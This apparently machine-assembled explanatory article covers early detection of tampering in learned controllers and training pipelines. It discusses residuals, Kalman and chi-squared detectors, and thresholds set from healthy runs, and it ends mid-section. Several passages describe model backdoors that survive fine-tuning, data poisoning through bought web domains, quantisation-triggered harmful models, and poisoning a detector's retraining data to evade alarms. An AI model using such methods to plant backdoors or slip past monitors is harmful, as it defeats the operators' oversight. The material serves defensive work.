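# Detecting tampering in learned controllers and training data before performance visibly degrades

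## Learned controllers, training pipelines and where they can be tampered with

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses a system's actions from its measurements and gets its behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules. Learned controllers now steer road vehicles, drones and robot arms. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a controller, its inputs, its training data or its training run, and it can happen long before anyone notices worse results. Performance has visibly degraded when a stated output measure, such as reward, tracking error or held-out loss (the error on data kept out of training), crosses a stated limit. Early detection aims to raise an alarm before then.

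The method comes from machine monitoring. Engineers compute a number that should stay small while the machine is healthy, set a limit on it from healthy runs, and raise an alarm when the number exceeds the limit. The number is usually a residual, the difference between what a model of the healthy system predicts and what the instruments measure. Whether this works for neural networks depends a good deal on how a learned controller gets its behaviour and who can access it during that process.

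### Feedback control, and a car that holds its speed

Cruise control is an everyday example of a feedback controller. In the terms of Bernhardsson's *Introduction to Control* (2020), the gas pedal is the input u, the car's speed is the output v, the driver's chosen speed is the reference r, and the slope of the road is the main disturbance. Many times a second, the controller reads the speed, subtracts it from the reference to get the error e = r − v, and sets the throttle accordingly. The throttle changes the speed, and the controller reads the new speed, which closes the loop. Engineers call the thing being controlled, here the car, the plant.

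The commonest rule for turning error into throttle has three terms:

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

P, I and D are fixed numbers that an engineer picks. The proportional term counteracts the present error, but FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a control textbook, explains that it does not force the error to zero on its own. Suppose P adds one per cent of throttle for each km/h of error, and a hill requires five per cent more throttle. The car settles roughly 5 km/h too slow, because the extra throttle lasts only as long as the error. The integral term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the throttle until the error is gone, so the car climbs at the speed the driver wanted. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps the controller anticipate future error.

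Feedback matters for detection because it keeps a system working even when the system's own parameters change, which FBSwiki lists among feedback's main benefits. A car with a worn engine still holds 100 km/h, but with the throttle further open.

The running example from here on is the same car with a neural network in place of the formula. The network takes in three numbers (measured speed, reference speed and the running total of past error), passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and outputs a throttle setting. It has 4,481 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, while the formula has three. Engineers don't choose these weights by hand. They are found over many simulated drives by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here, the reward shrinks as the car strays from the reference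 speed. The output measure is tracking error, the gap between the car's true speed and the reference, and the example uses 5 km/h as the limit for visible degradation.

The loop works as before with a learned controller, but an engineer can know much less about that controller. With three gains and a model of the car, the engineer can work out on paper whether the loop is stable. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, note that learned models inside control loops challenge verification methods that assume analytically specified controllers. A mechanic who finds that someone has doubled the integral gain can say what the change does, but could not tell this from reading fifty altered weights among a network's 4,481.

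The network, unlike the formula, also depends on its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the common assumption that training, test and run-time data come from the same distribution. If the simulated roads never rose by more than six per cent, there is little reason to trust the network on a twelve per cent slope. Whoever chooses the simulated roads therefore influences how the controller behaves.

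### From collected data to a deployed model

A training pipeline is the chain from collected data through training runs and saved checkpoints to the deployed model. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one point in training, which lets a developer resume after a crash or go back to an earlier state.

Hodge and colleagues describe a pipeline for safety-critical systems that starts from written requirements. Developers then build two separate datasets and train a model on one, without giving the training program access to the other. Independent testers verify the model, including near the limits of its performance. If it fails, the team gathers more data or rewrites the requirements. Once it passes, developers deploy it in the vehicle or robot with run-time monitors and an update strategy that specifies what happens when a monitor raises an alert.

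Language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, go through more training stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. Developers first pre-train the model on a large amount of low-quality internet text, then fine-tune it with supervised learning on a small set of ideal answers. Next they train a separate reward model on human comparisons between answers, and finally they use reinforcement learning to tune the language model to score well with the reward model. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the applications, so the party that deploys a model may know little about how it was made.

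In the other running example, a company at the end of that chain takes a small, openly released language model and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions. It has 20,000 training examples, some from its own support records and some from public web pages. The training run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, and the company computes held-out loss at each one, which here measures how badly the model predicts the text of answers it was not trained on. This model doesn't control a machine. We use it to illustrate the training pipeline, and the car to illustrate the control loop.

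### Four places where tampering can enter

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, and list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. Four of these give an attacker a way to tamper with the system. The fifth, query access, lets an attacker submit inputs to a model and study its outputs without altering anything. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction under which an attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

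| Where tampering enters | Capability in NIST's taxonomy | The car | The language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and commands | Testing data control; for generative models also resource control | A false speed reading, or an altered throttle signal | A doctored document that the model reads while answering |
| Stored weights | Model control | An overwritten weight file in the car's computer | A base model that its publisher altered before release |
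| Training data | Training data control | Doctored drives in the simulation logs | Planted text on the public web pages |
| Training procedure | Source code control | A changed reward function | A changed software library in the training run |

Tampering with sensor readings happens while the system is running. Singh and colleagues recount how physical adversarial examples (objects or markings designed to mislead a vision model) and the spoofing of lidar, a laser range finder, have shown that sensor inputs can redirect a system. Their threat model also covers compromised actuator commands, where the controller works correctly but something downstream alters its commands. The NIST taxonomy has no category for this because it leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. In that taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" to mean modifying an input so that a deployed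 model gets it wrong. People who build detectors use the word for tampering shaped to stay below an alarm threshold, and it has only that meaning from here on.

An attacker with model control changes the weights, either by overwriting a file or by offering a poisoned model for download. The change may add a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning by later users, and other work in which backdoors survived additional safety training. The company with the support model therefore cannot count on its own training to remove a backdoor from the model it downloaded. Controllers can carry backdoors too, and Singh and colleagues point to robot policies that keep their performance on ordinary tasks but act differently when a trigger is present.

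Some types of data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model trains on, are easier to detect than others. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on nearly everything, so the usual performance metrics tend to reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, while backdoor poisoning changes them when the input contains a trigger. All of these are easier to hide in a larger training set. Vassilev and colleagues quote an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, far more than any staff could read. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

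The taxonomy lists few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory and describes the attack as hard to mount because it requires some control over training. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In both cases the model kept learning from whatever came in after deployment, so its training pipeline was still open to tampering.

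An attacker who controls the source code might alter the training algorithm, its random number generator or a third-party library. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. By manipulating which units are switched off, the attacker can lower the model's accuracy on selected classes without changing the training data. Their taxonomy classifies this as model poisoning, along with direct changes to weights. The distinction between the two matters for detection, because a changed weight file differs from an earlier copy, whereas a tampered training run produces a file with no clean earlier version. Training code is also harder to check than other software because randomness is part of its normal operation.

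### Tampering, faults, drift and authorised updates

A fault is an unintended change that makes a system depart from its normal behaviour. Drift is gradual change in a system's surroundings, or ordinary wear in the system itself. An authorised update is a change that the people responsible have decided on and recorded. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change. All four may look the same in the measurements.

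A car that calculates its speed by counting wheel turns and multiplying by a stored tyre circumference could read two per cent too high for several reasons. Its tyres may have worn down and become smaller, so that they turn more often per kilometre. A garage may have fitted slightly smaller tyres at the owner's request, electrical noise may be adding false counts, or someone may have got into the car's computer and raised the stored circumference by two per cent. In each case, if the controller drives the measured error to zero, the car travels at about 98 km/h when the driver asks for 100. A detector that compares the reading with an independent speed estimate gets the same residual in all four cases, because the residual depends on the size of the error, not its cause. Identifying the cause requires other evidence, such as the service record, the log of software changes or an inspection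 of the sensor.

Timing helps a little in telling tyre wear from tampering, since tyres wear over tens of thousands of kilometres and an attacker can change a stored number in an instant, but the attacker can also change it slowly.

Hodge and colleagues discuss covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. The causes they list include more rain or fog than the designers expected, which is drift, as well as blurred cameras and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, which are faults. Drift and faults can look alike in the input data. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an attacker. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks,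 but an operator looking at an alarm has to consider those flaws as well as attacks.

Drift can also help an attacker avoid detection. Detectors for attacks on industrial plants are often retrained regularly on recent operating data, because a plant's signals drift as it ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm when the real attack comes. The detector is itself a learned model, so its training pipeline can be tampered with at the same points as a controller's.

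Authorised updates are the easiest changes to recognise if someone records them, but an undocumented update will look like tampering to the person on call. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call for documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting the affected parts, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. The same applies to alarm limits, since limits set from healthy runs before a change of base model describe the old system.

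### What a hash or a signature proves

Files can be checked more simply than by computing residuals. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one weight in the car's network changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature also identifies the signer, who combines the fingerprint with a secret key so that anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Vassilev and colleagues recommend hashes for datasets hosted at web addresses. The provider publishes the hashes and the downloader recomputes them. They won't match if someone has taken over an address and changed its content.

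A matching hash proves that the file is bit-for-bit identical to the one the provider hashed. A valid signature also proves that someone with the secret key signed it. Neither proves that the contents were sound when the file was hashed or signed. Suppose someone plants forty poisoned examples on a public web page, and a week later the company hashes a set of 20,000 examples that includes them. Every later check will pass. Similarly, a base model can carry a valid signature even if its own publisher put a backdoor in it. The taxonomy puts attestation after cleaning, so that datasets are attested once someone has removed the suspect samples, but it acknowledges that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult.

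Developers often quantise a model before deployment, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, and the quantised file needs its own hash. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can exploit widely used quantisation methods to produce a model that appears harmless at full precision but is harmful once quantised. Testing and signing only the full-precision file therefore doesn't verify the model that is deployed.

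Some data, such as new speed readings and training checkpoints, has no reference copy to compare against. Signing each speed message can show that it came from the chip in the wheel sensor, which helps against an attacker on the car's internal network, but it cannot show that the chip counted correctly. Training is meant to change the weights at every step, so nobody can know a new checkpoint's fingerprint in advance.

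Where a trusted copy exists, an operator should use a hash check. It catches a single altered weight before the car moves, needs no threshold tuning, and raises practically no false alarms. Residuals have to prove useful on live signals, data that was already wrong when it was signed, and training runs still in progress.

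## Why output can look normal after a change, and how residuals reveal it

An operator who has no trusted copy of a file has to judge the controller by its signals. The obvious one to check is the output people care about, such as the car's speed, but damage can go unseen there for a long time. The feedback loop may compensate for it, a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and an hourly average can hide a failure that lasts a few seconds.

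### How feedback hides damage

Consider a pump whose flow y is b times its drive signal u, so that y = b·u. When the pump is healthy, b is 1. An integral controller adjusts u to hold the flow at 1, but u cannot go above 2. Now let b fall by 0.01 an hour, through wear or because someone is tampering with the pump. After t hours the controller has to supply

u = 1/b = 1/(1 − 0.01t)

| Hours | b | u | Flow |
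|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The flow stays at 1 for 50 hours while u doubles. Then u reaches its limit and the flow drops by 0.02 an hour. If visible degradation means a flow below 0.95, it begins at 52.5 hours. An alarm set at u = 1.1 sounds after about 9 hours, about 43 hours earlier.

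The flow actually stays slightly below 1 throughout, because an integral controller changes u only while there is an error. If u rises by 10 an hour for each unit of error, the shortfall is 0.001 at the start and 0.004 at hour 50, small enough for ordinary sensor noise to hide.

A limit on u alone can cause false alarms. If the operator raises the wanted flow to 1.2, a healthy pump needs u = 1.2 and sets off the alarm. A residual avoids this. A model of the healthy pump predicts a flow of ŷ = u, so the residual r = y − ŷ = y − u is zero for a healthy pump at every setting. When the worn pump needs u = 1.1 to deliver a flow of 1, the residual is −0.1.

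Masking also occurs with proportional control alone. If u = K(1 − y), the flow settles at bK/(1 + bK). For K = 99, a pump whose gain b falls from 1 to 0.9 delivers 0.989 instead of 0.990. An operator can learn less about the plant from the output when the loop regulates that output more tightly.

An autopilot hid an engine failure in this way on China Airlines Flight 006 in February 1985, according to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. One outboard engine of the Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet, leaving less thrust on one side. For 3 minutes 40 seconds the autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left, to about 23 degrees, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not regularly check the control wheel.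 When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor his instruments, but it also found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control (findings reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*).

One actuator can also compensate for another. After the fatal crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in January 2021, investigators found that friction had stopped the right thrust lever from moving back when the autopilot required it. According to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, the left lever moved further back to compensate, and the two engines produced unequal thrust. The gap between the levers was the useful signal to monitor.

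Drone experiments give more systematic evidence. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a quadrotor 247 times with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to a propeller blade. At 10 per cent it followed almost the same path as a healthy drone, but it sometimes lost control at 15 per cent and consistently did so near 30. They computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. A system close to instability takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so the autocorrelation should rise with damage, and it did, though modestly. A value from a drone with 10 per cent damage exceeded one from a healthy drone about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 15 per cent damage, it did so 76 per cent of the time. One reading at 10 per cent damage is therefore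 weak evidence, and the method also needs healthy flights for comparison. Van Beers and colleagues suggest watching signals close to the controller's output and the plant's input, which in the pump example means u.

### When the sensor or the controller is at fault

If the target flow is 1 and the pump's flow meter starts to read 0.1 too high, the controller brings the reading to 1 but the true flow to 0.9, much like the car with the inflated speed reading. The next table compares this with other changes at the same target flow.

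| Change | Reading | u | Residual (reading − u) | True flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pump gain b falls to 0.91 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Meter reads 0.1 high | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| b falls to 0.9 and meter reads 0.1 high | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Dormant backdoor in the controller | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the faulty meter, the measured output looks perfect even though the flow is already wrong. The alarm at u = 1.1 doesn't sound because u has fallen. A lower bound on u, or a residual with limits on both sides, would catch the fault.

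When the pump and the meter are both off by the right amounts, the two effects cancel. No calculation based only on u and the reading can distinguish this from a healthy system, because the numbers are the same in both cases. To detect the problem, the operator needs a second flow meter that shares no parts or wiring with the first. Two faults would rarely cancel by accident, but someone who can alter both the pump and the meter might arrange it.

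Residuals can't reveal a dormant backdoor. If the altered controller has given the same command as the original would have for every input so far, then every signal in the loop is the same too, and so is any residual computed from those signals. Until the trigger arrives, an operator can only compare the weights with a trusted copy, examine the network's internals, or feed it unusual inputs in the hope of hitting the trigger.

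After the trigger, the pump's residual could stay near zero because it tests the pump and the meter but not the controller. For example, if the backdoor in the car's network opens the throttle fully, the car accelerates exactly as a healthy car would at full throttle, so the measured speed matches the prediction. To catch this, the operator needs a residual on the controller's output, such as the difference between its command and the command that a trusted copy or a simpler backup controller would give for the same inputs.

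### How an average hides a short failure

Suppose the car's tracking error averages 0.5 km/h over an hour, and a tampered network lets the speed fall 15 km/h below the target for 20 seconds on one steep hill. The hourly average rises to about 0.58 km/h, far below the 5 km/h limit, although the error was three times the limit for those 20 seconds.

Reinforcement-learning controllers have the same problem, since people usually judge them by their average reward. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded rewards from fixed, trained agents in simulated control tasks, where each attempt, or episode, lasts a set number of steps. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, they then changed gravity, the robot's mass or the penalty for its movements. Some changes lowered the reward fairly evenly through the episode, while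 others lowered it mostly in certain stretches. Rewards were also much noisier at some steps than at others, and they were correlated across hundreds of steps. A plain average ignores these patterns, and if it covers whole episodes, the operator also has to wait for the episode to end.

Their alternative gives each step its own weight:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here X is the list of rewards, Σ is the covariance matrix of healthy rewards (how much each step varies, and which steps vary together) and 1 is a vector of ones. The test reports degradation when s falls below a limit. In an episode with two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, the plain average has a standard deviation of about 5, mostly from the noisy step. Weighting each step by the inverse of its variance reduces this to about 1. A drop of 1 in both rewards is then about one standard deviation instead of a fifth of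 one.

Greenberg and Mannor report that their tests were more powerful than standard ones in simulation, often by orders of magnitude. Their proof that the weighting is optimal assumes normally distributed rewards and an equal drop at every step, so they also offer a version for drops at only some steps. Both versions need healthy episodes for comparison. The experiments used up to 10,000, though 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. The tests can detect a fall in reward sooner, but they cannot give a warning before the fall begins because reward is their only input.

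### Residuals from a physical model

The pump's residual came from one line of algebra. Real plants have momentum, noise and several sensors, so engineers often use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that runs a model of the plant alongside it and continually corrects the model using sensor readings. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, describe the plant with two equations:

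x_{k+1} = F·x_k + G·u_k + v_k

y_k = C·x_k + η_k

The state x holds whatever describes the plant at step k, such as the car's speed. F says how the state evolves without help, G how commands affect it, and C how the sensors measure it. The terms v and η are random noise. The filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it by

x̂_{k+1} = F·x̂_k + G·u_k + L·r_k, where r_k = y_k − C·x̂_k

The residual r_k, also called the innovation, is the part of the new reading that the filter did not predict. The matrix L sets how strongly r_k corrects the estimate. In a healthy system, r_k averages zero and has a covariance Σ that the engineer can calculate in advance.

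With several sensors, r_k contains several numbers. The chi-squared statistic combines them into one:

z_k = r_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ r_k

For one sensor, z_k is the squared residual divided by its variance. For p sensors in a healthy system, z_k follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so its average is p. The engineer picks a false-alarm rate and reads the threshold from that distribution. With two sensors, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step gives a threshold of 9.21.

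Dividing by Σ matters because sensors often err together. For example, two speed sensors might have residuals with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. If both read 1 km/h above the prediction, z is about 1.1, a normal value. If one reads 1 km/h above and the other 1 km/h below, z is 10 and the alarm sounds, although each sensor is still only 1 km/h from the prediction.

Small, lasting changes are hard to detect from a single step. With one sensor, a constant shift of one standard deviation raises the average of z only from 1 to 2, while the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is 6.63. Tunga and colleagues also sum z over a sliding window of ℓ steps, which gives a chi-squared variable with pℓ degrees of freedom. Over 20 steps, the same shift raises the average sum from 20 to 40, and the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 37.6. A CUSUM test also accumulates evidence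 over time but has no fixed window.

These thresholds are right only if the plant is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the model is accurate. A Kalman filter has another weakness, which follows from its update equation: it corrects its estimate using the readings it is supposed to check. Take one sensor with C = 1, F = 0.99 and L = 0.2, and let it suddenly start reading 1 km/h too high. The residual jumps by 1 km/h, but the estimate then moves towards the false reading. The residual ends up at

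(1 − F)/(1 − F + L) = 0.01/0.21 ≈ 0.05 km/h

After twenty steps, the estimate has nearly caught up with the biased sensor reading. An innovation test can therefore detect the initial jump but stop raising an alarm while the sensor is still wrong, and a slowly growing bias may never produce a noticeable jump.

### Residuals from a model learned on healthy data

When engineers lack good equations for a system, they can train a model to predict one signal from others in healthy operation. Uhlig, Selig and Neogi (2010), in *Health Monitoring via Neural Networks*, did this for a simulated model aircraft. They trained small networks, with ten hidden nodes each, on a 6.6-minute simulated flight that included stalls and inverted flying. The inputs included airspeed, angles and control-surface positions from a tenth of a second earlier. When they locked one aileron, a surface on the wing that rolls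 the aircraft, the aircraft rolled more slowly than the network predicted. The residual also spiked in healthy flight whenever a control surface moved, because the network didn't capture the aircraft's delayed response. They reduced the spikes by comparing each prediction with several recent measurements and keeping the smallest difference. This cuts false alarms, but it can shrink the residual from a real fault.

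A learned model is reliable only in conditions similar to its training data, so a large residual may mean only that the aircraft is in conditions the model wasn't trained on. To account for this, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, train several networks on the same healthy data. Each network predicts a value and how much noise to expect around it. If the networks disagree strongly, the method returns "out of range" and ignores the residual. If they agree, it reports a fault when the residual is large and returns "no conclusion" when it is small. It doesn't declare the system healthy in that case, because the system may have a fault that this residual cannot show.

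### Residuals from a relation between signals

A residual does not have to come from a prediction of a single sensor. Any relation that holds in healthy operation will do. In Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, the relation is between how hard a controller works and how well it tracks its reference. For each time window k they compute two numbers:

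E_u(k) = ∫ u(t)² dt  (control effort)

J_e(k) = ∫ φ(e(t)) dt  (tracking error)

The error measure φ can be the absolute error |e|, its square, or a version that gives later errors more weight. On healthy data they fit a line, J_e ≈ b₀ + b₁·E_u, and the residual is the distance from it:

r(k) = J_e(k) − (b₀ + b₁·E_u(k))

A disturbance such as a gust pushes the residual away from zero for a while. If the residual stays away from zero, the system itself has probably changed.

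The researchers tested the idea in simulation on a proportional-integral controller, the cruise-control rule without its derivative term, driving a linear plant with three states. They changed the reference to a new random value every 0.05 seconds because a settled loop, like a car at a steady speed on a flat motorway, gives almost the same effort and error in every window. The resulting points form a single cluster, which is not enough to fit a line. From 100 seconds of healthy simulation, the researchers obtained b₀ = 0.175 and b₁ = 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, and the line explained about 92 per cent of the variation in J_e.

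They then added a growing drift to the measured output. In one demonstration, the drift reached 10, more than five times the largest reference value, and the tracking error looked almost unchanged while the control signal climbed steadily. To detect the drift, they ran three tests on the residual: CUSUM, a Shewhart test (which checks each value separately against the healthy spread), and a sequential probability ratio test (which accumulates evidence for a drifted system over a healthy one). With a drift that rose to 1, a few windows left the healthy band, CUSUM flagged the change at around 40 seconds, and the ratio test flagged it at around 35 and 60. With a drift that rose to 3, CUSUM and the ratio test both detected it promptly. The drift shifted the line up or down but left its slope about the same.

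The results support the principle but are weak evidence for lead time. Baldo and colleagues report no false-alarm rate or detection delays over repeated runs. They tested one linear plant and no learned controller, and they list nonlinear plants, industrial data and retuned controllers as future work. The paper is also inconsistent about φ, ranking the integral of the absolute error best but then naming the time-weighted version as the one used for detection.

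The drift was added to the measurement, so it acts like the faulty flow meter. The controller kept the false reading close to the reference, so tracking looked good, but if the drift stood for a sensor error, the true output was wrong by roughly the size of the drift. The effort grew because the reference values lay close to zero, so the false reading pushed the plant far from its normal range, and because squaring u removes its sign. The pump's meter also read high, but u fell because the pump was working at a positive flow and the error was small.

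### Why one residual misses some faults

Engineers often choose the inputs to a residual so that certain faults don't affect it, to identify which part has failed. Bendtsen and Izadi-Zamanabadi (2002), in *FDI Using Neural Networks*, did this in a ship simulation. They wanted to detect a loss of engine gain, where the engine produces less torque for the same fuel, without confusing it with a faulty shaft-speed sensor. Their network predicts the ship's speed from the propeller pitch, the fuel setting and an earlier reading of that speed. The shaft-speed reading is not an input, so a fault in that sensor has no direct effect on the residual.

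The false shaft speed can still have an indirect effect, because the ship's controllers respond to it and change the network's inputs. The network does not predict well during fast changes, so the researchers stopped evaluating the residual whenever the inputs were changing quickly. In the test, as intended, the residual fell below its lower limit during the engine fault and gave no alarm for the shaft-speed fault 3,200 samples earlier. But an operator relying on this residual alone would have missed the shaft-speed fault, which the paper rates as the more serious of the two.

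Uhlig and colleagues unintentionally found a similar gap. Their first network, which predicted the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates together, showed aileron faults clearly but reacted only slightly to faults in the other control surfaces, so they trained separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw. Even with the right network, detection depends on timing. When they made the rudder half as effective, the prediction was wrong while the rudder was moving and accurate again as the yaw died away. A fault in a part that the controller isn't using may produce no residual until the controller uses that part.

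Mohammadi and colleagues handle this with a fault signature matrix, a table with a row for each residual and a column for each fault, marking which faults can affect each residual. An all-zero column means none of the residuals can detect that fault. If two columns are identical, the operator can see that something is wrong but not which of the two faults caused it. Tampering makes the table harder to fill in because the designer has to list the possible changes in advance.

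The sign of a residual can also carry information. In the pump example, a worn pump gives a negative residual and a meter that reads high gives a positive one. The residual of Baldo and colleagues becomes negative when effort rises and tracking stays good, because the line predicts more error at higher effort. An increase of 1,000 in E_u with no change in J_e lowers r by 0.0126, slightly more than its typical healthy deviation of 0.0106. If the controller later reaches its limit and tracking gets worse, J_e rises and raises r again. An alarm that triggers only on large positive values would miss the early drop and sound only after the output had degraded, if at all.

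Mohammadi and colleagues set limits on the residual at a distance J = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − P/2) either side of zero, where σ is the residual's predicted standard deviation, P is the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 1 per cent of healthy steps are allowed to raise false alarms, the limits are 2.58 standard deviations from zero. A single upper limit with the same false-alarm rate would be at 2.33, so checking both directions reduces sensitivity only slightly.

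## Setting a fixed threshold from healthy runs

The chi-squared thresholds described above depend on assumptions that the car with a neural network controlling its throttle doesn't exactly meet. An engineer can instead record how large the residual gets during healthy runs and set the threshold from those recordings. This works for any noise distribution, but it requires enough healthy runs, and they have to resemble the runs the detector will monitor later. A run is one whole drive for the car and one whole fine-tuning run for the support model.

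### Three sets of healthy runs

Healthy runs have three uses, and each needs its own set of runs. For example, an engineer with 120 healthy drives could use 40 to train the model of normal behaviour, which predicts the car's speed from its throttle and the slope. Another 20 could be used to set the threshold, and the last 60 would be held-out runs for testing the finished detector.

The forty drives used to fit the model are a poor basis for setting the threshold because the model was fitted to their noise as well. Its residual might peak at 0.8 km/h on those drives and at 1.2 km/h on new ones. A threshold of 0.8 km/h would then raise false alarms on a large share of new healthy drives.

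Researchers who monitor robots split their data similarly. *ReAP* (2026), which predicts when a robot's task will fail, uses about 30 per cent of successful runs to estimate the normal course of a run and about 70 per cent to set the width of the alarm band around it. It then measures false alarms on a separate split. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on 140 simulated runs of a robot arm and set its first threshold on 60 others.

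The held-out set is the one people are most tempted to skip, but the engineer needs it to estimate the false alarm rate. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among the twenty threshold drives, none of those drives can exceed it, so they would produce zero false alarms even if the scores were random numbers. That zero therefore doesn't help predict whether the next healthy drive will trigger a false alarm. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, set thresholds on two healthy training runs and still got false alarms on a third.

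Held-out runs also stop being a fair test if the engineer keeps adjusting the detector after looking at them. Trying five window lengths and keeping the one with the fewest held-out alarms turns the held-out runs into threshold runs. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this by locking every setting and then opening each test suite once. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), a study of alarms on training runs, the researchers acknowledge that they designed their second alarm procedure after seeing the results of the first, and that neither procedure has a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

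### Why a run counts as one observation

An hour's drive at ten readings a second gives 36,000 residuals, but they are less informative than that number suggests. They all share the same load, wind and tyre pressure, so they resemble one another far more than they resemble residuals from another drive.

Suppose the residual has a constant offset within each drive, that this offset varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.3 km/h, and that each reading also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h. An engineer who records a single drive with an offset near zero sees only the noise and sets limits at three standard deviations, or ±0.3 km/h. In about a third of later healthy drives, the offset alone is beyond those limits, and the alarm sounds for most of the journey. Recording ten short drives would have shown how much the offset varies, which even a ten-hour recording of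 the first drive would not.

Similarly, Wang treats each training run as one observation because successive checkpoints closely resemble each other, and declines to report an effect size from a single run. Two runs can also be less independent than they appear. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) studies grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The paper tested its detector on runs with fresh random seeds, and found that the detector behaved differently on a split that reused seeds.

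A low false-alarm rate per step can still produce many false alarms over a whole run. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) presents an attack detector for monitored systems and sets its threshold so that 0.1 per cent of healthy time windows raise an alarm. With data every ten seconds, that is about one false alarm every three hours. At the car's ten readings a second, the same rate would produce one every hundred seconds.

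The threshold can be set on one score per healthy run, the largest value the run's residual reaches. An alarm sounds during a run exactly when this score exceeds the threshold, so this choice controls the false-alarm rate per run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this score for two-armed robots, because whole runs can be interchangeable even when the time steps inside them are not.

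A plain maximum works poorly when some parts of a run are noisier than others. The car's residual might reach 3 km/h while the car pulls away and stay below 0.3 km/h at a steady speed. The highest healthy score then always comes from pulling away, and a fault of 1 km/h on the motorway stays well below the threshold. Dividing the residual by its usual spread at each stage of the drive solves this. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robot failures, computes the average healthy score at each step from one set of runs, then finds each run's largest scaled deviation from that average in a second set. The averages and spreads have to come from the fitting runs, because otherwise the same runs would be used both to compute them and to set the threshold.

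### From a number of runs to a false-alarm rate

Runs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Twenty drives by the same car on the same mix of roads, with nothing wearing out in between, are roughly exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but it is enough to calculate a false-alarm rate from the number of runs.

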